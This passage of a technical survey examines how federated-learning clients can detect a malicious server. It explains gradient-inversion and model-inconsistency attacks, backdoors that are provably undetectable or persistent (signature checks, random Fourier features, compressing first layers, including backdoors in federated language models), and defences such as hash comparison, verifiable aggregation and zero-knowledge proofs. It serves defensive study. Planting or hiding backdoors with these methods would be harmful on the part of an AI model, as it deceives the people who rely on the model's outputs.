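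Both attacks replace trained parameters with artificial ones, so the loss should jump if the server uses them partway through training. The first round is more dangerous because even an honest model performs no better than chance at that point, and the client has no earlier model to compare it with. If the initial model is supposed to be random, the operator could publish the seed that generated it, and each client could regenerate the parameters and check that they match.

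Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) call attacks of this type "often easily detectable" in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*. Their own attack is subtler, because its most effective versions mainly change the biases of the first layer. With these changes, the server recovered more than 90% of the examples in batches of several hundred on many datasets. The weights remain ordinary random numbers, so $D$, $R$ and the entropy would look normal, and the chosen biases needn't be ordered or evenly spaced. A client could notice the change in a newly initialised network whose biases should all be zero. Later in training, when honest biases vary too, the client would need the loss or gradient tests.

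The server did nearly as well on smaller batches without altering the model. In a randomly initialised network that starts with a fully connected layer, some neurons respond to only one example in a batch, and the server can read that example off the gradient. It then subtracts the example's contribution, which leaves other neurons with only one example each, and repeats the process. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 94% to 100% of photographs this way from batches of up to 128. They describe the network as honestly trained but tested random initial parameters, so the result applies most clearly to the first rounds of training.

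Modern image classifiers rarely begin with a fully connected layer, which helps explain why Valadi and colleagues found them hard to attack passively. A hospital that trains on patient tables may well use a network that does. A passive attack leaves the model unaltered, so every test for tampering would correctly pass it. D-SNR would probably pass it too, because the leak is spread over many examples and no single one dominates the layer. A client could count the neurons that only one of its examples activates, but even a low count would give little assurance, since each example the server recovers can expose others.

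## Are there alterations that no test of the model can find?

The tests described so far miss alterations that a better test might catch. SEER, for instance, passes every check of a single model but fails a comparison with an earlier model. An alteration can escape all possible tests if tampered models are statistically too similar to honest ones to tell apart, or if computing the evidence would take impossibly long.

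### A ceiling on every test

An honest server could send many different models in a given round, depending on which clients took part and how the random choices in training turned out. Let $P$ be the distribution of honest models and $Q$ the distribution of tampered ones, with densities $p$ and $q$. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set $A$ of models:

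$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \max_A |Q(A) - P(A)| = \frac{1}{2}\int |q(w) - p(w)|\,dw$$

A test divides all possible models into those it flags and those it passes. Its true positive rate is the probability of the flagged set under $Q$, and its false positive rate is the probability of the same set under $P$. Therefore

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \leq \text{TV}(P, Q)$$

If the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and tampered models is 0.1, a client that accepts a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 11% of tampered models, even if it has every weight and unlimited computing time.

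The actual true positive rate can be much lower than the distance allows. Suppose a server can send only three models. An honest server picks them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a malicious one with 40%, 30% and 30%, so the total variation distance is 0.1. Flagging the third model every time gives a true positive rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 20%. To get down to 1% false positives, the client would have to flag that model only one time in 20, and it would then catch 1.5% of tampered models.

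Repeated tampering gives the client more evidence. If the server makes an independent alteration at distance $\delta$ in each of $k$ rounds, the ceiling rises to $1-(1-\delta)^k$, which is 65% for ten rounds at a distance of 0.1.

The ceiling also limits the harm a server can do. A client could test accuracy, so tampering at a distance of 0.1 can lower the model's average accuracy by at most ten percentage points. Similarly, if tampered models are very close to honest ones, an attacker with unlimited computing power could extract nearly as much data from the honest ones. A backdoor largely avoids this limit because it does its harm on inputs that almost never occur by chance.

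### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it flip the model's decision on any application by changing the application slightly.

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. The distributions of honest and tampered models may still be far apart in total variation distance, as long as finding the difference would take too much computation.

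The definition has two main versions. In black-box undetectability, the tester can only run the model on inputs of its choice, while in white-box undetectability it also has the model's full description, including every weight. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the white-box guarantee is stronger because a tester who has the weights can still run the model.

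The first construction works for any model and relies on digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge one. The attacker builds a signature check into the model, which treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the attacker has encoded. Otherwise it behaves normally.

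The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It establishes black-box undetectability, because a tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to see anything unusual. Someone who inspects the weights might notice the signature check, but still couldn't efficiently find an input that triggers it.

A hospital that only measures a model's accuracy on its own records is a black-box tester, so it would miss this backdoor. But a client in a federation also has the weights and knows the agreed architecture. The server would have to build the signature check into that architecture, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't prove that it could do so without leaving detectable signs.

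The second construction is white-box undetectable, but covers a much narrower class of models. Random Fourier features are a way of training a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i v_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The trainer draws the weights $g_i$ from a normal distribution and the offsets $b_i$ at random, leaves both fixed, and trains only the output weights $v_i$. The attacker follows the same procedure on the same data but draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks normal, except that the inner product of each $g_i$ with a secret vector $s$ is almost exactly a whole number plus one half.

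Adding $s$ to an input therefore shifts every cosine by half a turn. For example, if $g_i \cdot x + b_i$ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If $g_i \cdot s$ is 2.5, adding $s$ raises this sum to 2.6, and the cosine becomes −0.81. Every term in the model's sum changes sign, so its answer flips.

Finding the pattern without $s$ is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same problems being hard. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative. This version assumes instead that no efficient algorithm can find a moderately large group of mutually connected points hidden among randomly connected points.

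In both white-box constructions, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so a proof that training followed the agreed steps would not expose the backdoor unless it also covered where those numbers came from.

Anyone who obtains both an original input and its altered version can test for the backdoor in random Fourier features. They can subtract one input from the other to get $s$, then take the inner product of $s$ with every $g_i$. A long list of near half-integers would be strong evidence of tampering.

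An undetectable backdoor may give the attacker little extra power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that outsiders without the key can efficiently find small input changes that fool the same network even more effectively.

### Extending the proofs to larger networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained in any way, provided that honest trainers also obfuscate their models before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. The paper assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, which means that no efficient test can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size was obfuscated.

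Their attacker converts the trained network into a logical circuit, adds a backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The trigger is in the least significant digits of the input, such as the last digits of a salary. They describe the work as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider such obfuscation far from practical. The attack is also a poor fit for federated averaging, because hospitals that had agreed to train an ordinary network would notice if they received an obfuscated circuit instead.

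Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction needs no obfuscation and hides the backdoor statistically, so even unlimited computing power would not reveal it reliably. It applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed matrix of normally distributed random numbers that reduces $n$ inputs to a smaller number $m$. The inputs must be whole numbers, and the later layers can train but must not stretch or shrink differences too much.

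The attacker picks a secret vector $z$ of ones and minus ones and draws the matrix so that multiplying it by $z$ gives almost zero. Adding $z$ to any input then hardly changes the output, even though it changes the input substantially. With the 2022 backdoors, by contrast, a tiny change to the input causes a disproportionately large change in the output.

They prove that the total variation distance between honest and tampered networks is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Hiding the tampering requires no cryptographic assumption. They make one, again about lattices, only to show that outsiders can't find $z$ or anything comparable.

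A simple test comes close to this limit. The client sums the squares of all the weights in the first layer. This sum averages $mn$ for an honest matrix, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2mn}$, and about $mn - m$ for a tampered one. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on clothing images with $n = 784$ and $m = 256$. For these sizes, the honest average is 200,704 with a standard deviation of about 634, and tampering lowers the average by about 256, or 0.4 standard deviations. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test would catch only about 2.7% of tampered networks.

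A better test might exist for a network of this size, because the limit of $\sqrt{256/784}$, about 0.57, is too loose to rule one out. Bogdanov and colleagues did not calculate the exact distance. Taking part in more rounds wouldn't help the client, since the first layer is the same every time.

| Backdoor | Models the proof covers | Testers it defeats | Assumption behind the hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
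| Signature check | Any model | Efficient, can only run the model | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | Efficient, with all the weights | Lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU neurons | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | Efficient, with all the weights | Finding a hidden group in a random network is hard |
| Obfuscated network | Any network, if honest ones are obfuscated too | Efficient, with all the weights | Secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
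| Compressing first layer | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Any, up to a limit of about $\sqrt{m/n}$ | None |

Most networks in real federations fit none of the white-box rows. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the 2022 white-box proof needs weights from a known random distribution, and that nobody can write down the distribution of a pre-trained model's weights. This doesn't make pre-trained models safer, because a client that doesn't know what honest weights look like has nothing to compare the received weights with.

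That paper and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) both adapt the 2022 approach to trained image classifiers. In one of the second paper's tests, a trigger made ResNet18 mistake one type of blood cell for another 96% of the time, compared with 19% for the clean model, and overall accuracy stayed at 98%. On colour photographs, the trigger made the model mistake ships for trucks 93% of the time, compared with 33% for the clean model, but overall accuracy fell from 94% to 91%.

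The paper gives a formal guarantee of undetectability, but a client could notice a three-point drop in accuracy. A hospital with 1,000 test records would expect chance to shift its measured accuracy by less than one point, so it could see the drop if it had kept an earlier global model. It could not detect the change this way in the blood-cell case.

### Does the backdoor survive further training?

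Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor can survive intact when the bank trains the model a little more. They call a network persistent if the gradient of the loss is zero at its current weights, so that gradient descent never changes it. Any network can be made persistent by placing three copies side by side and adding a final neuron that outputs the majority answer. A small change to any single weight can affect at most one copy. The other two still form the majority, so the output doesn't change and every gradient is zero.

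A malicious server could hardly use this on a whole global model, because the network would be three times as large and every client would find that its training had no effect.

The signature backdoor can use the same principle less noticeably. Ordinary inputs always fail the signature check, so with suitable neurons the gradients for the check's weights are zero, while the rest of the network learns normally. In federated averaging, every client's update to those weights would then be zero, so the backdoor would stay unchanged from round to round.

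The result covers only changes that come from the gradient of a loss on the model's outputs. Weight decay, which many training programs use, shrinks all the weights a little at each step, and differential privacy adds noise to them. Either could gradually damage the signature check. A client could also look for weights that none of its examples affect, though ordinary networks can have such weights too.

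Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can survive further training. The one in random Fourier features looks fragile. If the secret vector $s$ has 25 non-zero entries, its length in their construction is 10. Moving a neuron's weights by only 0.05 in the direction of $s$ changes the product of the weights and $s$ by 0.5, and the cosine no longer flips. Ordinary federated averaging trains every layer, so it would probably remove this backdoor if a server planted it in the initial model. Bogdanov and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring that the first layer stay fixed.

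Experiments with ordinary backdoors, which have not been proven undetectable, suggest that a little extra training does not remove them. *IU* (2026) fine-tuned backdoored ResNet18 classifiers on clean images amounting to 1% of a large image collection. Before fine-tuning, the backdoors worked on 73% to 91% of images with the trigger, depending on how much of the training data the attacker had altered. Fine-tuning lowered these rates by 4 to 8 percentage points. A federation trains for many more rounds on much more data, so a backdoor from an early round would probably fade more than it did in these experiments.

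The server therefore has its best opportunities after the last honest average and in any initial weights that the clients keep fixed. No proof yet shows that a change made after the last average to a typical trained network would be undetectable to a client with all the weights. For changes to the initial weights, Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem covers only networks with a fixed random first layer, which MedGemma does not have.

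If the initial weights are supposed to be random, a published seed would expose both white-box constructions from 2022. The server should not choose the seed alone, because it could try many seeds and keep one that suited it.

None of these theorems shows that a server can extract data undetectably, because they concern a model's answers and not what a client's update reveals.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

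A user can sometimes make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested smoothing, which adds random noise to an input several times, runs the model on each version and averages the answers. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the outputs range from −1 to 1, the smoothed answers for two inputs $x$ and $y$ satisfy

$$|\tilde h(x) - \tilde h(y)| \leq \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\lVert x - y \rVert$$

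With a noise level of $\sigma = 10$, changing an input by a distance of 1 can move the answer by at most 0.38. This holds for any model, even one built maliciously. But more noise also makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows $\sigma$ can use a larger change.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) identifies a more basic weakness. An attacker who wants a wrong answer for one input can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near it, so averaging over them doesn't help. The paper proposes asking the model about random inputs that the attacker couldn't have predicted and working out the answer from those. It compares this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

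Suppose the right answer is always $2x + 1$, but the attacker has made the model return 50 at $x = 0$. The defender queries the model at $x = 3$ and $x = 5$ and gets 7 and 11. The line through these points gives 1 at $x = 0$, which is correct. The defender repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median of the results, in case the attacker has corrupted a few of those answers too.

The method magnifies small errors. If the model had answered 6.9 and 11.1, the line would give 0.6, so errors of 0.1 would have grown to 0.4. With $n$ inputs, the basic method's error grows roughly in proportion to $n$, although an improved version reduces this when the noise in the true labels is harmless. However, the defender needs no labelled examples, and the number of questions does not depend on $n$, whereas training a linear model from scratch would take at least on the order of $n$ examples.

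The guarantee depends on the true relationship between inputs and outputs being close to a simple function, such as a linear one or a polynomial, and on knowing how the inputs are distributed. The only assumption about the model is good average accuracy, which the defender can check. A hospital might meet these conditions for a simple risk score based on a few measurements, but it has no reason to expect them to hold for medical scans.

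*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies the limits of such defences. In its setting, the attacker chooses the function the model should compute, but the trigger is a random input. The defender has the model's full description but no correctly labelled examples. With unlimited computing power, defending is exactly as hard as learning the function. With realistic limits on computing power, defending is strictly easier than learning, but becomes impossible once the functions are complex enough to support obfuscation. Modern networks may well be that complex, so a general defence against backdoors in them seems unlikely.

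Even a perfect method of cleaning a model would protect only its predictions. A client that cleans every model it uses does not learn whether the server tampered with any of them. Cleaning also does not prevent data extraction, because the client has already sent its update by the time it cleans the predictions.

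## What can clients establish together that none can establish alone?

A single client can compare a model only with its own data and what it saw in earlier rounds. Several clients can also compare the models they received and pool what they know about their updates. This lets them check some things exactly instead of estimating how unusual a model looks. The simplest check is whether they all received the same model.

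### One honest copy among altered ones

Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, found that a malicious server can get around this without breaking the cryptography, by sending different models to different clients in the same round. They call this model inconsistency.

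In the first attack, gradient suppression, the server sends the honest global model to one target client. It sends every other client a model whose neurons are all inactive, so training can't change it and those clients' updates are zero. In the three-client example, the contributions were 300, 600 and −600. If A is the target, they become 300, 0 and 0. Secure aggregation still works as designed, but the sum it gives the server is A's contribution alone, 300.

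The attack takes one round and works for any number of clients, even when each client takes several local steps, as in FedAvg. It reveals the target's whole update except the biases of the last layer, which make up about 0.004% of the parameters in ResNet50, a large image classifier. How much the server can learn from the isolated update depends on the network. Valadi and colleagues could rarely reconstruct images from modern classifiers.

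The target client received exactly the model an honest server would have sent, so it cannot detect the tampering by testing that model. The total variation distance between the honest and tampered cases is zero, which means any test flags both equally often.

The other clients can easily detect this, because honest training almost never produces an all-zero update. They can also keep the target's update masked by leaving the round, since secure aggregation reveals a sum only if enough clients take part. Both depend on the client software checking for zero updates before it sends them.

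Pasquini and colleagues also suggest a subtler version, in which the server sends the target a poorly trained model and the other clients a well-trained one. Well-trained models produce small updates, so the target's update dominates the sum, with some noise from the rest. The other clients have a good model and ordinary updates, so they have no reason to leave. The target might notice that its model has become worse, for instance by using Carletti and colleagues' loss test.

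### A trace of two parameters

The second attack, the canary gradient, lets the server determine whether the target trained on one particular example, such as a certain patient's scan if the target is a hospital. The server alters the target's model so that two chosen parameters change only if the example is in the batch. It alters the other clients' models so that these parameters never change. The sum for these parameters then comes from the target alone.

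Pasquini and colleagues tested this on ResNet20, a small image classifier, where two parameters are about 0.0007% of the total. They tried 50 target images for each of six combinations of private data and the data the server used to prepare the attack. The server never missed an image that was present. It was right about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128 images, and more than 96% in the worst setting. The errors were false alarms caused by similar-looking images.

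Here the server also alters the target's model, so the target could in principle detect the change. But the server can introduce the change while training on the normal task, which keeps the model's accuracy close to normal, so a test that looks for a jump in the loss would probably miss it.

The other clients see two zeros in an update with hundreds of thousands of entries. Pasquini and colleagues found that zeros become more common in honest updates as training progresses, so a client can't tell these two from ordinary zeros. Leaving the round after a zero update therefore doesn't work as a defence here.

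### Comparing the copies

Both attacks require the server to send different models to different clients, and clients can check for that directly. Each client sends the others a hash of the model it received, a short fingerprint that changes if any parameter does. If any two hashes differ, the clients stop before sending their updates. An honest server sends everyone the same parameters, so this check has practically no false positives. It doesn't suit asynchronous federations, where clients train on different versions of the model by design.

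Clients in an ordinary federation have no direct channel to each other, so the server would relay the hashes and could replace them with matching ones. To prevent this, each client signs its hash and the others check the signature. Pasquini and colleagues point out that this requires an extra round of communication, which is a burden for phones. Clients can combine that round with the key exchange that secure aggregation requires, but some protocols skip the key exchange in many training rounds.

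Their other remedy needs no extra round. Each pair of clients generates its shared mask from both a secret and the model, so that masks cancel only if the models match. In the earlier example, A and B agreed on a mask of 500, A and C on −200, and B and C on 900. Suppose A has the honest model while B and C have an altered one. B and C still agree on 900, but B derives a mask of, say, 130 for its pair with A, and C derives 740. The three messages are then

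$$300 + 500 - 200 = 600, \qquad 0 - 130 + 900 = 770, \qquad 0 - 740 - 900 = -1640$$

and they add up to −270 instead of 300. In the real protocol, the masks cover the whole range of numbers, so the server's total is indistinguishable from noise.

Ma, Woods and colleagues (2023) adopt this defence in *Flamingo*, a protocol that reuses one set of secrets throughout training. Clients add the model's hash to the seed of each mask, which according to the paper adds no overhead. Flamingo and a later protocol, Armadillo, both rely on a small group of clients to help unmask the sum. In Armadillo, that group also takes a majority vote on the hashes.

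Binding the masks to the model protects the targeted client but doesn't show why the round failed. Signed hashes do show why, so they are more useful to a consortium that wants to hold its operator accountable. If the server must also sign every model it sends, two different signed models from the same round would be evidence that an outsider could check.

*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a protocol that protects the target without requiring clients to compare models. The server learns the total for a parameter only if at least $t$ honest clients contributed to it. Under gradient suppression only the target contributes, so the server learns no totals. The protocol also helps when every client receives the same altered model, if the attack depends on entries that are non-zero for only one client.

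However, the protocol reveals which entries of each client's update are non-zero. The canary attack is designed to get this information. In Bonawitz and colleagues' keyboard example, it would reveal which words someone typed.

### Keys that the server doesn't control

Signed hashes and model-bound masks both depend on clients knowing each other's public keys. If the server hands out the keys, it can give client A keys it made itself and then impersonate clients B and C. Pasquini and colleagues therefore assume that a trusted authority certifies keys in advance, as Bonawitz and colleagues do for their protocol's protection against a malicious server.

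Model-bound masks also need at least one honest client besides the target. If the server controls all the target's partners, it knows their secrets and can compute the masks for whichever model the target holds.

Flamingo also requires a trusted source of randomness and limits how many decryptors, the clients who help unmask the sum, can drop out or be malicious. The malicious share of decryptors plus twice the share that drops out must be less than a third. If 5% drop out, for example, just over 23% can be malicious.

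Four cancer centres could exchange keys at a meeting, but phone owners don't know each other, and the company that runs the server may also run the directory of keys. The phones would need an independent authority, or at least a public record that would show if the company had given different people different keys.

### Checking the sum with a random vector

Even if all clients hold the same model, it may be the wrong one. Verifiable aggregation lets clients check that the result is the sum of what they sent. EIFL, by Liao and colleagues, does this with an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the products.

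Suppose three clients have the local models (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 4), which add up to (6, 7). All of them know the vector $V = (5, 3)$. The models' inner products with $V$ are 11, 18 and 22, which add up to 51. The inner product of $V$ with the correct total is also 51, because adding the models before or after taking inner products gives the same result. If the server returns (7, 7), the inner product is 56 and the clients know that something is wrong.

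But a server that knows $V$ in advance can return (9, 2), which also gives 51. Earlier schemes such as VERSA therefore keep $V$ secret from the server, and they fail if a client leaks it. EIFL instead generates $V$ from the server's own answer:

1. Each client masks and signs its local model. The server adds up the masked models and sends everyone the masked total.
2. Each client hashes this total and uses the hash as the seed for a random vector $V$ as long as the model.
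3. Each client computes the inner product of $V$ with its own local model, masks and signs the result, and sends it to the others through the server.
4. The clients exchange encrypted information that lets them remove the masks. Each client then computes the global model and checks that its inner product with $V$ equals the sum of the clients' inner products.

Nobody knows $V$ until the server has sent its total, and a different total would have produced a different $V$. For example, if the server's false total of (7, 7) leads to $V = (2, 9)$, the clients' inner products are 20, 15 and 40, which add up to 75, but the false total's inner product is 77. The check should also fail if the server sends different totals to different clients, because they would then use different vectors.

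With 100 clients and a model of 100,000 parameters, verification took each client about 0.17 of 8.8 seconds in a simulation on a desktop computer. It added about 8 kilobytes to the 937 that each client exchanged. The extra data depends only on the number of clients, not the size of the model. In separate training runs, EIFL's accuracy was between 0.2 and 1.7 percentage points lower than FedAvg's, mainly because it rounds parameters to 16 bits.

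A server needs only one false total that passes the check, so forging a result is easier than Liao and colleagues suggest when they argue that it would require searching the entire space of possible models. The server can keep a harmful change fixed, vary an unimportant parameter and test each version privately before sending anything. If the check uses random numbers from a range of $R$ values, each attempt succeeds with a probability of about $1/R$, whatever the size of the model. A range of $2^{32}$ would require only a few billion attempts, while $2^{128}$ would make the search infeasible.

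*Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) proves that a forged sum passes a related check with a probability of at most $\max(1/R_b, 1/R_w)$, where $R_b$ and $R_w$ are the sizes of the two number ranges the scheme uses. Neither of the scheme's two servers sees the final result of a forgery, so neither can test attempts in advance unless the two collude.

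### Who computes the next model?

In EIFL, each client removes the masks and computes the global model itself. Pasquini and colleagues note that verifying the sum is meaningless if the server alone then updates the parameters, because it could verify one model and send out another.

Clients who compute the model themselves also prevent a server from inserting a backdoor after the last honest average, when no later training would weaken it. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), which studies backdoors in federated language models, warns that ordinary secure aggregation doesn't stop a server from altering the final model. It suggests protocols that verify the aggregation, but notes that they still add heavy overhead for models with billions of parameters. The cancer centres that combine only small add-on modules for MedGemma would have much less to verify.

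EIFL's guarantee assumes that no client helps the server. In the example above, the server could add (1, 0) to the total while the third client reported the inner product for (3, 4) instead of (2, 4), and the check would pass. But that client could have caused the same error by submitting (3, 4) in the first place, since verifying a sum does not stop a client from tampering with its own update.

Clients in EIFL also receive each other's public keys through the server. If the server can substitute its own keys, it can forge the signatures that the check relies on, so a real system would need to get the keys from somewhere else.

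### Proving that the server ran its outlier test

An honest server that excludes suspicious updates would still fail EIFL's check, because its result would no longer be the sum of all the updates. The clients then need evidence that the server excluded the right ones, but they can't inspect each other's updates.

The server can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. Han, Wu and colleagues use such proofs in *Kick Bad Guys Out!* for CustodianFL, whose server first compares clients' models with past ones and, after an alarm, with each other.

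The proof system handles only addition and multiplication of whole numbers, so the server converts every parameter into a whole number and replaces harder operations with checks on their results. For the square root of $y$, for instance, it supplies an answer $x$ and proves that $x^2 \leq y \leq (x+1)^2$. To prove that matrices $A$ and $B$ multiply to $C$, it picks a random vector $v$ and shows that $A(Bv) = Cv$, which takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. EIFL's random vector relies on the same idea.

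| Model | Time for the server to make the proof | Time for a client to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier (CNN) | 33 seconds | 3 milliseconds |
| Text model (RNN) | 96 seconds | 3 milliseconds |
| ResNet-56 | 100 seconds | 3 milliseconds |

The proof is 128 bytes long, so even a phone could check it. But these times cover only the single layer that CustodianFL normally tests. The calculation behind the proof grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a proof for the whole CNN, which is about 151 times as large as that layer, would take about 83 minutes per round on the same machine.

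Even with the proof, a server could run the test correctly on models it had made up, because Han and colleagues describe no step in which clients commit to the models they sent. The proof also keeps the detection thresholds secret, so a client can't tell whether the server chose them to exclude someone.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) uses commitments to tie the proof to the clients' real updates. A commitment is a sealed form of a value. Once a client publishes it, the client can't change the value, and nobody can read it without the matching key. Anyone can add up the sealed values to get the sealed total.

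1. Each client rescales its update to a standard length and publishes a commitment to every parameter and to the original length. The commitments go on a public board that nobody can edit, with a signature that covers the round number. The server also receives the keys to the commitments.
2. The server adds up the rescaled updates and measures the cosine similarity between each update and the total.
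3. It accepts the updates whose similarity is at or above a public threshold and publishes a sealed 1 or 0 for each client.
4. It averages the accepted updates at their original length and proves that every step was correct.

Anyone who checks the proof also checks that it includes every commitment signed for that round, so the server can't drop or add a client undetected. The sealed ones and zeros that record each client's result hide which clients were rejected and how many, which makes it harder for attackers to learn how close to the threshold they can get without being rejected.

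Lesaignoux and colleagues chose cosine similarity because medians and Krum require sorting, which takes a lot of computation to prove. Average accuracy loss stayed below 4% across the attacks and settings they tested, and the proofs took minutes to make and check. One version uses the average similarity as its threshold, which could exclude up to half the clients in a round where everyone is honest. Lesaignoux and colleagues also propose a test for whether the server should split the clients at all.

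### Hiding updates while testing them

Lesaignoux and colleagues let the server see every update in full. They deliberately leave out secrecy from the server because it is hard to combine with the other two goals. Most outlier tests take different steps depending on the data, such as swapping two values when one is larger. A calculation on hidden data has to follow the same steps whatever the values are, or the steps would reveal something about them, so it always takes as long as the worst case.

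One way around this is to have each client prove something about its own hidden update. RoFL and EIFFeL both do this, as does Armadillo, the protocol by Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*. Armadillo's clients prove that their updates are no longer than a limit $B$ with the help of an old theorem, which states that every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares. The client finds whole numbers $a_1$ to $a_4$ such that

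$$B^2 = \lVert \Delta \rVert^2 + a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2 + a_4^2$$

and proves that the equation holds without revealing any of the values on the right. For an update of (3, 4) and a limit of 6, the client has to make up 36 − 25 = 11, which is 9 + 1 + 1 + 0. For an update of (6, 2), the four squares would have to add up to −4, which is impossible. The client must also prove that all the numbers are small, because the protocol's arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, where −4 would look like a very large positive number.

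EIFFeL allows almost any check of a single update, but each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients. RoFL limits an update's length and its largest entry, but a misbehaving client can force the whole training round to stop. Armadillo sets the same limits and can finish the round even if clients misbehave. It takes three rounds of communication regardless of the number of clients, whereas an earlier protocol with the same guarantee takes 9 to 13 for 1,000 clients.

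Limiting the length of each update stops the enormous ones that ruin a plain average, and Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that this is enough to protect the accuracy of a large federation. But a reversed update is as long as the honest one, and Baruch and colleagues' backdoors needed only small shifts. To catch these, the server would have to compare the clients' hidden updates with each other.

These protocols may also be weaker against a malicious server than they appear. Ma and colleagues prove Armadillo's privacy only against a server that follows the protocol. They say the stronger claims for RoFL and ACORN are unproven once the checks on clients' inputs are included.

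| Design | Hides each update from the server | Limits tampered updates | Lets clients check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFL | Yes | No | Yes, for a plain sum |
| Armadillo | Yes, if the server follows the protocol | By length and largest entry | No |
| CustodianFL | No | By an outlier test | Partly, for one layer |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues | No | By an outlier test | Yes |

### Attested hardware

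Trusted execution environments offer a way to pursue all three goals at once. The program inside can read every update and run any outlier test at normal speed, while the operator sees only the result. When the program starts, the chip computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer controls, so the server operator can't forge the signature. A client checks the signature and confirms that the hash matches the expected program before encrypting its data for that program.

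The Gboard system that Daly and colleagues described in 2026 runs all of its training in attested hardware. Hospitals could instead keep training locally and move only the averaging into such hardware. The program running there could then test the updates, average them and send everyone the same model, without having to prove each step.

Attestation shows which program is running but not whether that program does what it should. Someone has to read its code and confirm that the published version produces the expected hash. Clients also have to trust the chip, and current chips have known weaknesses. An attacker who extracted a signing key could produce a valid signature for a program that wasn't running.

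### Correct results from bad inputs

A server that controls some of the clients can corrupt the model without breaking any of these rules. In the three-client example, the server could add a fake client that claims 100 examples and sends an update of +47. The weighted average of the four updates would then be +10, and the global model would move from 10 to 20. Every client would receive the same model, the sum would be correct, and attested hardware would confirm that the right program had calculated it.

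A limit on the length of updates would help. If the limit were 6, one fake client could move the model only to 11.8, but ten could move it to 14.5. An outlier test offers no protection once fake clients outnumber real ones, because it would exclude the real clients. The server could still truthfully prove that it had followed the rules.

The defence against fake clients again depends on control over the keys, because whoever issues them has to confirm that each one belongs to a real participant. Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest group signatures, in which a manager gives each member a signing key. Anyone can then check that a member signed a message without learning which member, and can detect a member that submits two updates in the same round. The manager has to be independent of the server, or the server could enrol as many members as it liked. The four cancer centres already know each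 other, so a fake fifth centre would be hard to hide.

Comparing hashes also can't expose a bad starting model if the server sent the same one to everyone. Verified sums prevent the server from replacing the model later, but only for clients that have checked every round since a starting model they trust. A backdoor in the starting model may survive even if every later step is correct.

A client that misses rounds also doesn't see how the model changed during them. With Lesaignoux and colleagues' public board, it could check the proofs for those rounds. A hospital that skipped one or two could do this easily. But each of the Gboard phones described earlier went at least 561 rounds between turns, so even at one minute per proof, a phone would need more than nine hours to catch up.
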